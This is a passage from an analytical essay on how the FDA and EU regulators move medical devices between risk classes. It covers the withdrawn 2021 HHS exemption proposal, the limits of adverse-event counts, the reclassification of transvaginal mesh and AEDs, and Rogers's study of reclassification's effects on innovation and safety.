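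FDA proposed moving 112 tier 1 device types from class II to class I and exempting them from 510(k) review. In February 1996, it announced that it had moved 111 (FDA, 1996). These and 11 types already in class I made up a list of 122 newly exempt types, which included oxygen masks, patient scales and dental floss.

FDA published the weights, the cutoff score of 30 and the limits on reports, but its proposal did not give the ranges that made a frequency "high" or "medium". A manufacturer could therefore read the formula but could not check FDA's arithmetic for its own device. For *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), a study of what happened after reclassifications, the economist Parker Rogers had to approximate the scores from reported deaths and injuries. Rogers describes the cutoff as "previously undisclosed", which is only partly right.

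FDA did not rely only on the score. It had never issued the performance standards that were supposed to control these class II devices, so only general controls had applied. Few injuries under general controls are fairly good evidence that general controls are enough. The argument's weakness is that those controls had included 510(k) review, which FDA was now removing. To justify the exemption, FDA argued that the features that made these devices safe were well established, and that users would notice a dangerous change before it hurt anyone or the change would add little risk.

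Rogers, writing in ProMarket, calls the score a crude measure and criticises FDA for ignoring the effects on innovation and prices. Rogers also estimates that serious adverse events fell after devices moved to class I, which suggests that the cutoff was, if anything, too cautious. But FDA had picked simple devices whose faults users could usually see, so the result may not hold for devices with hidden faults.

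### The proposal of January 2021

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), FDA's parent department, relied much more on counting. During the Covid-19 pandemic, FDA had temporarily relaxed 510(k) requirements for many devices to increase supply. On January 15, 2021, in the last week of the first Trump administration, HHS's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* proposed permanently exempting 83 class II device types and one unclassified type from those requirements.

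HHS started with 184 device types that the temporary policies covered and that normally needed clearance. It searched MAUDE for reports on each type from November 2010 to November 2020. It found no reports for 34 of the 84 types on its final list. The other 50 had reports, but none that the reporter had labelled as a death. On this basis, HHS decided that 510(k) review was no longer necessary for any of the 84.

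HHS had a serious argument about cost. It estimated that preparing one 510(k) submission costs between $100,000 and $4 million, and argued that such a barrier needs to bring a matching safety benefit. It also thought established manufacturers had an interest in keeping the barrier. It saw the pandemic as a chance to compare reports on the same devices with and without the review requirement.

The comparison was limited because the period without the requirement lasted less than a year and some of FDA's policies were narrower than a full waiver. The ventilator policy, for example, let makers modify ventilators that FDA had already cleared. Reports from those months therefore provide little evidence about devices that FDA has never reviewed.

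The list included about ten kinds of radiology software, such as programs that look for signs of cancer or fractures in scans, and none had any reports. AuntMinnie's *FDA proposal to relax 510(k) rules on AI raises eyebrows* quoted a critic, Harvey of the consulting firm Hardian Health, who pointed out that most such AI products were only just reaching the market. The American College of Radiology's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021) announced a joint objection by three professional societies. RAPS reported that device and digital health companies largely opposed the plan too, although it would have spared them the cost of submissions. Their opposition is consistent with HHS's suspicion of established firms, but also with the companies thinking the method was bad.

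HHS and FDA, by then under the Biden administration, withdrew the proposal on April 16 in a second notice with the same title (2021), mainly because HHS had relied on MAUDE alone. A low count of reports in the database may mean that a device is safe, that few people use it or that few people report its failures, and the data don't show which. HHS had acknowledged most of these limits in January but still went ahead with the proposal.

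The two agencies also listed what the count had left out. HHS had not looked at recalls, which FDA routinely considers, and had no evidence on effectiveness. If a device for measuring eye pressure gives a wrong reading, a doctor may choose the wrong treatment, and nobody may ever connect the result with the device. HHS had also judged 50 device types on deaths alone. One of them, listed as an implanted catheter, had no death reports but 52 reports of injury and 13 of malfunction. Even the count of deaths was doubtful, because the people who file reports sometimes choose the wrong category.

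FDA had used a different test since 1998. Under it, the agency considers whether a device type has a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks, whether the features that make it safe are well established, whether users would notice a harmful change in time, and whether changes would be likely to alter the device's class. HHS had not applied any of these factors in January. They matter for devices such as home ventilators. One type was on the list and had no reports in ten years, but a patient who depends on a ventilator may not be able to wait for someone to notice a fault.

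Some of the objections were legal or clerical. The power to exempt class II devices does not cover unclassified devices. The law also requires the health secretary to act through the FDA commissioner, and the agencies found no evidence that anyone had consulted or informed FDA beforehand. The list contained mismatched names and codes, so readers could not always tell which devices HHS meant to exempt. For example, a long-term oxygenator appeared twice under two different, incorrect product codes.

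### How much a clean record rules out

The objection to counting reports can be made exact. Suppose that each use of a device has the same probability *p* of causing a serious event, and that uses are independent. The probability of no events in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%. Then *np* = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

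*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 uses without an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the record cannot show that.

Now suppose that people report only a fraction *r* of events. The regulator sees events at the rate *rp*, so the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*rn*).

If people report one event in ten, *r* is 0.1 and the bound after 3,000 uses without a report is 3/300, or 1 in 100. At that rate, the device would have harmed about 30 people. The regulator would expect three reports but would still have a 5% chance of receiving none.

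| Uses without a report | Upper bound if people report every event | Upper bound if they report one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |

MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, doesn't show how many times a device was used or what share of its failures was reported. A device type with no reports might have been used three million times or thirty, and if it was thirty, the lack of reports rules out almost nothing. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011), a review of the 510(k) system, similarly concluded that where surveillance is weak, a lack of known injuries gives little reason for confidence in the review process. An absence of reports is good evidence of safety when a device is heavily used and most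 of its failures are reported. Patient scales and examination lights with clean records are probably safe, because they have been used long and heavily and people can see their faults.

A product's record usually can't rule out an unacceptable risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose that strict duties add $100 to the cost of each use of a product and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 billion. The duties are worth imposing if the catastrophe would otherwise happen more than once in 10 million uses. To rule out that rate, a regulator would need 30 million uses without a reported event, even if people reported every event. If they reported only one in ten, it would need 300 million. A catastrophe is harder to overlook than a minor injury, so *r*, the share of events reported, may be close to 1, but most products haven't had even 30 million uses when a regulator has to choose a tier. A product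 with no reported catastrophes can therefore easily be risky enough to justify the strictest duties.

Regulators can learn more from the smaller failures that tend to precede deaths. If one malfunction in a thousand is fatal, malfunctions will show up long before deaths do. HHS had counted only deaths for 50 of its device types, which excluded the reports most likely to warn of a rare fatal fault. Laboratory tests can also help, because engineers can force a failure that might take millions of ordinary uses to appear.

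The formula also assumes that uses are independent, which is doubtful for software. Every copy of a program has the same flaws, and 3,000 scans from one hospital may never include the kind of patient on whom it fails. Many errors probably go unreported, too. If a program misses a tumour, the patient may learn of the tumour a year later and have no reason to suspect the software. If people reported only one such error in a hundred, 3,000 scans without a report would be compatible with an error rate of 10%.

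FDA has since had to consider the question again, because a new petition asks it to exempt several kinds of radiology software from 510(k) review. The American College of Radiology (2026) filed comments on the petition in February 2026. The products are more common than they were in 2021, so limited use is less of a problem, but the technology has also changed. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the chest X-ray program that FDA cleared through 510(k) in September 2026 runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Years of trouble-free use of older detection software would be weak evidence of how such a program fails.

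## Devices moved to or kept in the highest class

FDA rarely moves a device up to class III. Its yearly tables since 2013 list six regulations that moved devices up a class, and four of those only moved devices from class I to class II. The only devices that moved to class III were surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse and blood lancets reused on several patients. FDA also kept ten device types from the pre-1976 backlog in class III and ended their makers' access to 510(k).

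### Mesh, from clearance to removal

In pelvic organ prolapse, the tissues that hold up the bladder, uterus or rectum weaken, often after childbirth, and the organ drops into the vagina. A surgeon can repair the damage with stitches and the woman's own tissue (native tissue repair) or reinforce it with mesh. Surgeons had used mesh for hernias since the 1950s. In the 1990s gynaecologists began cutting it to shape and implanting it through the vagina, and manufacturers then designed products for that purpose.

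FDA had put surgical mesh in class II in 1988, so makers could get the new products cleared by comparing them with older mesh. FDA's *Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Repair of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (2019), a history written for an advisory panel, reports more than 100 clearances for this use between 2002 and 2013. Makers supplied no original clinical studies, though some later submissions cited published ones. They tested the mesh in the laboratory and in animals. Such tests can show that a material is strong and that the body tolerates it, but not that women do better with it than without it.

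By 2008, FDA had received more than 1,000 reports in three years about mesh used for prolapse and for urinary incontinence. That October it warned doctors of infection, pain and erosion, in which the mesh works its way through the vaginal wall, but it described the serious complications as rare. Reports about prolapse repairs then rose more than fivefold, to 1,503 in the three years to 2010. FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011) gives several possible reasons for the rise, including more operations, more products, more injuries and publicity from the 2008 warning. FDA could not tell how much each contributed, so it turned to the medical literature. A review of 110 studies, covering 11,785 women, put the rate of erosion at about 10% within a year of surgery. More than half of the women with erosion from non-absorbable synthetic mesh needed an operation to cut the mesh out. In July 2011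 FDA told doctors that serious complications were not rare.

Manufacturers' sales data suggest that the reports had missed most complications. In 2010 about 300,000 American women had prolapse surgery. Surgeons used mesh in a third of these operations and placed it through the vagina in three-quarters of those, or about 75,000. If 10% of these led to erosion, about 7,500 women had that one complication, while FDA was receiving about 500 reports a year on all complications of prolapse mesh. This implies that fewer than one case in ten reached the database, though the comparison is rough because many erosions are minor.

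An advisory panel met in September 2011 and concluded that special controls could not make transvaginal mesh for prolapse reasonably safe and effective. It recommended moving only that use to class III, as FDA eventually did, and keeping mesh for incontinence and prolapse mesh placed through the abdomen in class II. Starting in January 2012, FDA ordered manufacturers to compare their products with native tissue repair and to follow patients for three years. It issued 131 of these orders to 34 manufacturers, most of which chose to stop selling the mesh.

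| Date | Step | Time since first warning |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | FDA issues its first warning | – |
| July 2011 | FDA warns that serious complications are not rare | 2 years 9 months |
| September 2011 | Panel recommends class III | 2 years 11 months |
| January 2012 | FDA starts ordering studies | 3 years 3 months |
| April 2014 | FDA proposes class III | 5 years 6 months |
| January 2016 | FDA moves the mesh to class III | 7 years 3 months |
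| July 2018 | Deadline for approval applications | 9 years 9 months |
| April 2019 | FDA orders the last products off sale | 10 years 6 months |

The legal critics count 17 years from about 1999, well before FDA issued any warning. Even counting from the panel's advice, FDA took more than four years to issue the final order. It was not waiting for better evidence in that time. The final order, *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2016), states that the agency knew of nothing new since the panel met that would justify a different result.

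About 200 people and organisations commented on the proposal. Some 70 were patients or relatives describing injuries, and about 50 comments asked for a ban, a recall or a suspension of all surgical mesh. The consumer group Public Citizen says in *Banning sales of surgical mesh* that it petitioned for a ban on the transvaginal products in 2011 and that FDA refused in 2014. FDA can ban a device only if it finds an "unreasonable and substantial risk" of illness or injury, and can order a recall only if it finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. FDA did not think the evidence met either test.

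The test for class III was easier to meet, because FDA had to show only that the class II controls were inadequate and that the mesh posed a "potential" unreasonable risk. Once the mesh was in class III, its makers had to prove that it was safe and effective, and FDA no longer had to prove that it was dangerous. Gaps in the evidence therefore began to count against the products. One commenter asked FDA to leave a kind of mesh made from animal tissue in class II and sent 18 publications in support. Six of them covered fewer than 15 patients each, and only three of the rest were randomised trials comparing the mesh with native tissue repair. FDA found too little evidence that this mesh was safer than the synthetic kind and moved both to class III.

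Makers could keep selling for some time after the move. The device law requires them to apply for approval within 90 days of FDA's order or 30 months of the final classification, whichever is later. For a newly moved device, the later deadline is the 30-month one, which fell on July 5, 2018. Two commenters wanted the requirement to apply at once, but FDA replied in *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Surgical Mesh* (2016) that it had no power to shorten the period. Boston Scientific and Coloplast applied for approval of three products in total and could keep selling them during FDA's review, as The Hospitalist explained in *Alternatives exist, but questions remain*.

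The standard the makers had to meet also changed. In 2016 FDA said that an application should contain at least one year of results, with longer follow-up after approval. In February 2019, seven months after the deadline, a new panel advised that mesh should work better than native tissue repair at three years and be about as safe. FDA adopted that test and turned down all three applications in April. It explained publicly that it needed evidence that mesh worked better than surgery without it (American Hospital Association, 2019). Australia had already removed transvaginal prolapse mesh from its market in December 2017, and the United Kingdom had paused its use in 2018. The British regulator acknowledged that the pause, which followed pressure from patient groups, was not based on new scientific evidence.

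### What the ordered studies found

FDA required both companies to finish following the women already in their studies. It reviewed the final results in 2021 and 2022 and reports that mesh and native tissue repair had similar effectiveness and safety after three years.

*Transvaginal Mesh Compared With Native Tissue Repair for Pelvic Organ Prolapse*, by Kahn, Varner and colleagues, reports one of these studies, which Boston Scientific paid for and developed with FDA staff. It compared 225 women who had mesh with 485 who had native tissue repair. The study was not randomized, so the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. A repair counted as a success if the organs stayed up, the woman felt no bulge and she needed no further treatment. Mesh repairs succeeded in 89.3% of cases and native tissue repairs in 80.2%. After adjustment the gap was 6.5 percentage points, with a 90%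 confidence interval from −0.2 to 13.2. Mesh was therefore no worse than native tissue repair, but the study could not show that it was better. Serious adverse events were about equally common, at 3.1% with mesh and 2.7% with native tissue repair.

That result depended on how success was defined. The main measure accepted a prolapse that came down exactly as far as the hymen, the usual reference line. A secondary measure required the prolapse to stay above the hymen, and on that measure mesh was better by 10.6 points, a statistically significant difference. But the better anatomy made little difference to the symptom that had brought most patients to surgery, since about 92% of women in each group felt no bulge.

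Other trials found no clear difference between mesh and native tissue repair. *Common surgeries for pelvic organ prolapse are comparable and safe* (2024), from the US government institute NICHD, reports on 360 women randomly assigned to one of three operations. After three years, treatment had failed in 29% of those with transvaginal mesh and 43% of those with native tissue repair. The researchers judged the two statistically similar, but a gap that wide could reflect a real benefit from mesh. Sokol, Tu and colleagues (2024) also found mesh neither better nor worse at three years. The British trial *PROSPECT*, which randomised 1,348 women having a first repair, found no benefit from mesh after six years, and 8.4% of the mesh group had needed surgery for mesh complications. It found no difference in chronic pain.

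FDA still considers the balance of benefit and risk unfavourable, because only women who have mesh can experience erosion. It seems reasonable to ask for some extra benefit from a permanent implant that is hard to remove. But the decision depended on that choice of standard. If FDA had asked only that mesh be no worse, the studies it ordered would probably have supported approval.

The standard is hardest to defend for women whose native tissue repair has already failed. Cundiff, a specialist quoted by MedTech Dive, argued that a more durable repair is worth the added risk for some patients, and noted that surgeons could still place mesh through the abdomen. Long-term evidence weakens the argument for transvaginal mesh. *Subjective outcomes 12 years after transvaginal mesh versus native tissue repair* followed women with recurrent prolapse in a randomised trial. Two-thirds of the women felt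 much better, with little difference between the groups, but 40% of those with mesh had needed another operation, twice the risk in the native tissue group. Because the follow-up took 12 years, the mesh was an older design.

### Defibrillators and the objection about access

An automated external defibrillator (AED) analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and gives a shock if one could help. AEDs were one of the backlog types that FDA kept in class III. FDA proposed keeping them there and requiring premarket approval in March 2013, and made the decision final in January 2015.

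Recalls were the main reason. Mooghali and colleagues count more than 40 in the three years before the decision, affecting over 2 million devices. ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016) gives totals of about 72,000 adverse event reports and more than 100 recalls from January 2005 to September 2014. Faults in an AED are easy to miss because the machine may hang on a wall for years before someone needs it to save a life.

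The proposal drew 66 comments and one petition for a lower class, according to the Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation (2015). Some commenters feared that the cost of approval would raise prices, slow innovation and leave fewer AEDs in public places. This was a serious objection, because a person in cardiac arrest has no good substitute for a shock. If a working AED raises the chance of survival by *s*, and a fraction *f* of the machines fail when needed, then keeping the faulty stock loses *f* × *s* lives per arrest compared with a stock that always works. Removing every machine loses a further (1 − *f*) × *s*, which is the larger loss whenever *f* is below one half. If 2% of machines failed, removing them all would lose 49 times as many lives as the faults did. A regulator should therefore seek better AEDs but keep the old ones available until replacements arrive.

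FDA answered the objection by delaying enforcement. Because AEDs were already in class III, the law gave makers only 90 days to apply, compared with the 30 months it later gave makers of mesh. RAPS reported that FDA had announced it would not enforce the requirement until July 29, 2016 for makers that gave notice by April 29, 2015 that they intended to apply. The extra 15 months were meant to let companies gather any missing evidence and prepare their applications while their machines stayed on sale.

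FDA allowed much more time for batteries and electrode pads. AED owners have to replace both periodically, so a ban on selling unapproved accessories would in practice have forced older machines out of use. FDA first set a date in early 2020. Stryker's *Customer notification*, a manufacturer's notice to its customers, records two extensions. The first, to February 2021, gave hospitals and other facilities time to buy approved AEDs, and the second, to February 2022, was because of the pandemic. Owners of old machines thus had seven years from the original order.

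AEDs remained on the market after the change. FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* lists approved products that include Cardiac Science's Powerheart and an Avive Solutions model approved in October 2022. The change was meant to reduce failures, but a list of approvals cannot show whether the new machines fail less often.

### Metal-on-metal hips and the European implants

Metal-on-metal hip replacements, in which a metal ball turns in a metal socket, were also class III devices that makers sold through 510(k). The moving surfaces can shed particles that damage the surrounding bone and muscle. In August 2010 DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, recalled its ASR hip, which surgeons had implanted in about 93,000 patients worldwide. Data from the joint registry for England and Wales had shown that about one in eight patients with the implant needed another operation within five years.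 FDA ordered follow-up studies of metal-on-metal hips in May 2011. In January 2013 it proposed requiring premarket approval, and in February 2016 it made the requirement final and gave makers 90 days to apply. Most makers had already left the market, and none obtained premarket approval for a total hip replacement of this kind.

The European Union moved breast implants from class IIb to class III in 2003, and hip, knee and shoulder replacements in 2005. France and the United Kingdom had requested both changes, and women had petitioned the European Parliament about complications from breast implants. For a class IIb implant, a notified body could approve the maker's quality system without examining the design of each product. For class III, it had to examine the design file. The Commission moved the joint replacements less because of any one failure than because hips and knees bear heavy loads,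 surgeons were giving them to younger patients who would need them for longer, and makers often changed a design after collecting clinical data on it.

Commission Directive 2003/12/EC applied from September 2003 and gave makers of breast implants already on sale six months to have them reassessed. Directive 2005/50/EC applied from September 2007 and gave makers of replacement joints already on sale until September 2009 or September 2010, depending on how they had obtained their certificates.

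| Device | Change | Time allowed for products already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Prolapse mesh (US) | Class II to III, 2016 | 30 months to apply, then sale during review |
| AEDs (US) | Kept in class III, 2015 | 18 months for machines, 7 years for accessories |
| Metal-on-metal hips (US) | Kept in class III, 2016 | 90 days to apply |
| Breast implants (EU) | Class IIb to III, 2003 | 6 months from the date the rule applied |
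| Hips, knees and shoulders (EU) | Class IIb to III, 2005 | 2 or 3 years from the date the rule applied |

The stricter European class did not prevent a scandal over breast implants, because reviewing a design offers little protection against a manufacturer that secretly makes something else. In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling its implants with industrial silicone. The implants were class III devices with a valid certificate, but the design file that the notified body had examined described a medical-grade gel.

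### Why upward moves are rare and slow

Injury reports prompted FDA to examine mesh more closely, but it based its classification decision on a review of published studies. For AEDs, FDA acted on recalls, and registry data revealed problems with the ASR hip. All of this information accumulated only after thousands of people had received the devices. Some delay is unavoidable when makers can sell a device without clinical evidence, because the first large body of data comes from patients who have already received it.

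That does not explain the years between the 2011 panel and the 2016 order. FDA had quicker tools, and using them probably made reclassification seem less urgent. Its warnings reached surgeons at once, and its study orders alone led most makers to leave the market. Few outsiders were pressing for class III, since patients' groups mostly wanted a ban.

A regulator's intervention also does more harm once people depend on a product. Demanding clinical studies before the first sale would have delayed something that nobody yet used. Once the product is on sale, surgeons have trained with it, hospitals have bought it and some patients may have no good alternative. Strict duties are still worth having when *pH* exceeds *C*, but *C* now includes the harm to people who go without the product. That addition to *C* was very large for AEDs. It was small for mesh in a first prolapse repair, because the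 operation worked about as well without it.

A transition period reduces that cost but leaves the hazard in place for longer. Mesh sales had shrunk by 2016, but if surgeons were still doing a tenth as many transvaginal mesh operations as in 2010, they would have done about 19,000 over 30 months. At the 10% rate, those operations would have led to about 1,900 erosions. On these figures, the law gave the longer grace period to the wrong device. Makers of mesh, which had an adequate substitute, automatically got 30 months, while makers of AEDs got 90 days until FDA extended the deadline on its own authority. Congress had based the length of the period on a device's legal history, regardless of whether patients had an alternative.

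### Whether class III produced better evidence

The best evidence on mesh came from studies that FDA ordered in 2012, four years before it moved the mesh to class III. FDA could have ordered them without changing the class. It did so with mini-slings, which are small meshes for urinary incontinence, ordering 14 studies from seven makers and leaving the devices in class II. In 2024 it concluded that mini-slings worked as well as traditional slings over three years, with similar rates of harm.

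Class III gave FDA the power to act on weak results. If the mesh had still been in class II in 2019, FDA would have needed grounds for a ban or a recall to force it off the market, and in 2016 it had said it had grounds for neither. The prospect of class III also improved the studies. In its 2012 orders, FDA suggested that makers design their studies to support a later approval application as well. For makers who showed interest, it checked whether the study plans would suit both the order and an application.

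The drawback was that most makers preferred to stop selling their mesh. By early 2019, FDA's 131 orders had led to four continuing studies of five products. Many women have a mesh that its maker stopped selling after 2012, and for most of those products nobody completed the three-year comparison FDA had asked for.

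## Devices moved to a lower class, and what followed

FDA's tables list 33 moves to a lower class since 2013 and 10 to a higher one. One reason is that new kinds of device start in class III, the highest class, by default. FDA (2020) notes that this happens without any decision by the agency. Many of these devices turn out to be fairly safe, and the dangerous ones can't move any higher.

The legal definition of class III also favours moves down. A device belongs there only if it supports life, matters greatly to health or carries a potential unreasonable risk, and if FDA also lacks the information to conclude that general and special controls would make it reasonably safe and effective. Years of use often supply that information, even though the device's role and potential risk rarely change. In the Federal Register's *Cardiovascular Devices; Reclassification of Nonroller-Type Cardiopulmonary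 Bypass Blood Pumps* (2015), FDA explained that it puts a device in the lowest class that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, so a device can move down even if it is still dangerous.

### How special controls replace individual approval

Under PMA, FDA judges each maker's evidence about its own product. When FDA moves a device type to class II, it does much of that work once for the whole type by listing the ways the device can hurt people and writing special controls to address them. Each maker then shows, usually in a 510(k) submission, that its product meets those controls.

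FDA did this for ECMO, the equipment that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs or heart have failed. The equipment had been in class III since 1982. In FDA's *Anesthesiology Devices; Reclassification of Membrane Lung for Long-Term Pulmonary Support* (2016), the agency named 11 risks and matched each with controls, including these:

| Risk | Special controls |
|---|---|
| Too little oxygen reaches the blood | Laboratory tests, tests in living subjects, labelling |
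| Damage to red blood cells | Design requirements, materials tests, laboratory tests, labelling |
| Bleeding | Tests in living subjects, labelling |
| Inflammation and other tissue reactions | Materials tests, labelling |
| Infection | Sterility and shelf-life tests |

Two advisory panels agreed unanimously that ECMO is life-supporting, and both largely supported class II anyway. The first panel, in 2013, reviewed only the use of ECMO in children. Its members were uneasy about that limit because doctors were increasingly using ECMO in adults, so FDA called a second panel in 2014 to review the adult data.

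Public Citizen told the first panel that ECMO should stay in class III for every use and that makers should have to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness by a set date. A commenter also wrote to FDA that a life-sustaining device needs clinical trials. FDA replied that it can still ask for clinical data in class II, and it wrote the special controls so that the evidence required depends on what the maker claims. To sell ECMO as a general tool for patients likely to die of acute lung or heart failure, a maker may be able to rely on animal studies or published research. To name a particular condition or group of patients on the label, the maker needs clinical evidence for that use. FDA thought the literature already supported some of these claims, such as treating newborns who have inhaled meconium, but found too little support for others, including trauma and acute respiratory distress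 syndrome.

Asking for more evidence for more specific claims is sensible, but doctors can still use equipment with only the general label to treat acute respiratory distress syndrome, because the syndrome is a form of acute respiratory failure. The commenter had warned that makers would have less reason to study new uses if doctors could adopt them without the studies. FDA answered that it generally regulates the use a seller claims for a device. That describes its powers fairly, but it doesn't give makers a reason to run the studies.

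The law also gives FDA an option short of reclassification. The agency must consider whether controls after a class III device goes on sale could replace some of the evidence of effectiveness required before sale (FDA, 2015).

### Splitting the heart pumps

FDA had regulated non-roller-type blood pumps as a single class III type since 1980. In June 2015 it split them into bypass pumps, which moved to class II, and heart-support pumps, which stayed in class III. Both kinds run for less than six hours. The advisory panel unanimously supported class II for the bypass pumps, which surgeons had used for decades. Most members thought there was too little information to write special controls for the support pumps. ECMO patients depend on their equipment just as heavily, and for longer, so FDA seems to have given more weight to the amount of evidence than to the danger to the patient.

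A split by use depends heavily on labels. One commenter called the plan an "enormous and dangerous loophole", because a company could get 510(k) clearance for a bypass pump that surgeons would then use to support failing hearts. FDA answered that the new regulation limited what makers could claim, and it required makers of bypass pumps to remove all other uses from their labels. Surgeons may still use the pumps in other ways. The split remained in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR.

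Another commenter feared that the bypass pumps would lose the safeguards of PMA, such as inspection of the factory before approval and FDA's power to withdraw approval later. FDA pointed out that makers had typically sold these pumps through 510(k) all along, so the move took away no safeguard that patients had. For most devices left over from before 1976, a move from class III to class II also changed little in practice. To learn what happens when makers switch from PMA to 510(k), researchers have to study devices that had been through PMA.

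### Rogers's comparison

In the December 2025 version of *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studies 12 device types that FDA moved from class III to class II, including spinal fusion devices and digital mammography systems. Each had at least one earlier premarket approval (PMA) submission. Rogers also studies 56 types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, that FDA moved from class II to class I in the 1990s. Rogers left out class III types that companies had petitioned FDA to move, because patents for those types jumped in the year of the announcement, and companies may have petitioned when they already had something to sell.

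The method is called difference-in-differences. For each outcome, such as the number of patents per year, Rogers estimates

effect = (moved types after − moved types before) − (comparison types after − comparison types before).

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as general growth in patenting. Because FDA moved device types in different years, Rogers builds a separate set of comparisons for each move and "stacks" them into one analysis. This avoids using a type that has already moved as the benchmark for one that moves later.

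The result depends on the comparison group, so Rogers uses three. The preferred group matches each moved device type with two types that FDA never reclassified and that had similar numbers of patents, submissions or injury reports beforehand. The second contains types that treat similar conditions. For example, it compares daily-wear contact lenses with extended-wear ones. The third contains types that FDA moved only after the years in the study, so they may have been nearly ready to move.

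The ranges below cover all three comparison groups, except for prices. The figures are averages per device type per year, and the prices are for medical procedures that use the devices.

| Outcome | III to II: before | III to II: change | II to I: before | II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +141% to +302% | 16.5 | +63% to +212% |
| New devices submitted to FDA | 0.95 | +316% to +337% | – | – |
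| Firms submitting their first device | 0.07 | +600% to +643% | – | – |
| Firms new to patenting in the type | 3.9 | +164% to +284% | 7.5 | +72% to +171% |
| Price of related procedures | $1,653 | No clear change | $147 | −32% |
| Reports of hospitalisation | 0.25 | +2.9 to +3.1 reports | 0.14 | −1.1 to −3.4 reports |
| Reports of death | 0.08 | +0.3 to +1.1 reports | 0.21 | −0.1 to −0.4 reports |

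The 600% rise in new entrants started from a very low base of about 0.1 firms a year per device type. A typical device type went from one new firm every 14 years to one every two years, or about five extra firms a year across all 12 types. That is still a large change for markets that newcomers had almost never entered. Submissions rose by about 850% among the firms with the least experience of FDA review and by only about 50% among those with the most. Cost probably explains much of this. A 2010 survey of mostly early-stage companies, which Rogers cites, put the average FDA-related cost of a new device at $75 million through PMA and $24 million through 510(k).

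Submissions jumped as soon as FDA moved a device type to class II, while patents rose gradually, so some of the first new products probably already existed, perhaps on the European market. The later patents suggest that firms also began new research. Rogers found patents by searching for words from FDA's descriptions, a method that also picks up related drugs and other technologies. Limiting the search to patents that a language model classified as describing devices reduced the effect by about a third, but it was still clear.

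The evidence on innovation is weaker for moves from class II to class I. The rise in patents is not statistically significant in the preferred comparison, and it disappears when Rogers counts only patents in the main medical category and excludes drugs.

The price result is also fragile. Rogers could link only 15 of the 56 class II device types to outpatient procedures with insurance data, and more than half of the 15 are laboratory tests. A language model made the links. The reported 32% fall is a change in the logarithm of price, which is equivalent to a fall of about 27%. When Rogers instead used links made by human coders, which covered more device types, the estimated fall was about 13% after the same conversion.

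Rogers reports that serious adverse events rose after devices moved from class III to class II, but the overall increase was not statistically significant. In the preferred comparison, however, reports of hospitalisation showed a statistically significant rise of about three per device type per year (95% interval roughly 0.6 to 5.3). Some of this rise must come from greater use, because more products were on sale. Rogers couldn't adjust for use, since only three of the 12 device types had usable insurance data. For deaths, the interval runs from about zero to nearly two extra reports per type per year. These results don't show that the moves caused harm, but with only 12 device types the study could easily miss a real increase.

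Rogers estimates that after devices moved from class II to class I, hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than they would have been without the move. Deaths were an estimated 40–70% lower, though that figure is less certain.

### Why less review might make devices safer

Rogers offers two explanations, legal liability and the maturity of the technology. In the 1990s, FDA clearance often protected makers of class II devices from lawsuits, because courts held that federal review overrode claims under state law. Makers of class I devices had no such defence, so a move to class I removed both the review and the legal protection.

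In Rogers's model, a maker that faces lawsuits spends money on safety until the last unit of effort costs as much as it saves in damages. Leaving out the cost of raising money, it chooses the level of effort *x* at which

*ψ* = −*L* × *D*′(*x*),

where *ψ* is the cost of a unit of effort, *D*(*x*) is the expected damages per year and *L* is the discounted number of years the product will sell. A maker with full legal protection has no reason to do more than FDA requires. If FDA requires little, the threat of lawsuits can produce more effort than the review did. The effect should be weaker for small firms, which cannot pay out more than they own and can escape the largest claims through bankruptcy.

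Rogers tests this by comparing firms of different sizes. After devices moved to class I, the largest firms became more than 150% more likely to file a patent that mentions safety, and serious events fell less among small firms. But Rogers had data on assets only for publicly traded companies, so the test leaves out the small private firms that should be least afraid of lawsuits.

Rogers also studied more than 200 class II device types that FDA exempted from 510(k) review in 2015, and found no significant change in their serious events or recalls. Most of these devices had no legal protection left to lose, because the Supreme Court had weakened it in 1996 in *Medtronic v. Lohr*. The result fits the liability explanation, and it also suggests that 510(k) review was adding little safety for these devices. However, the date of the court's decision complicates the earlier result. FDA began moving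 the devices in the main study to class I that same year, so their makers would soon have lost much of their protection even if the devices had stayed in class II.

The maturity explanation is that engineers and regulators learn over time how a device fails. Early on, review before sale may catch faults that nobody expected. Once the faults are well known, written standards can do the same job. For each type of device moved to a lower class, Rogers compared the change in the share of reports that were serious with the age of the technology. The fitted line shows no change in safety at about 30 years for moves from class III to class II and at about 63 years for moves from class II to class I. Older technologies became safer after the move.

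Rogers notes that more than 80% of current class III types have passed the 30-year mark, which suggests that many could move down. The statistical support for a 30-year cutoff is thin. When Rogers used the number of serious events instead of their share, the link with age was only marginally significant for class III types (*p* = 0.08) and not significant for class II types (*p* = 0.29). All 26 types in the pre-1976 backlog were more than 30 years old when FDA decided their class, yet it kept ten of them, including automated defibrillators, in class III. A device's age may therefore be a good reason to review its class, but not to lower it automatically.

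### Fiedler's objections and the changing estimates

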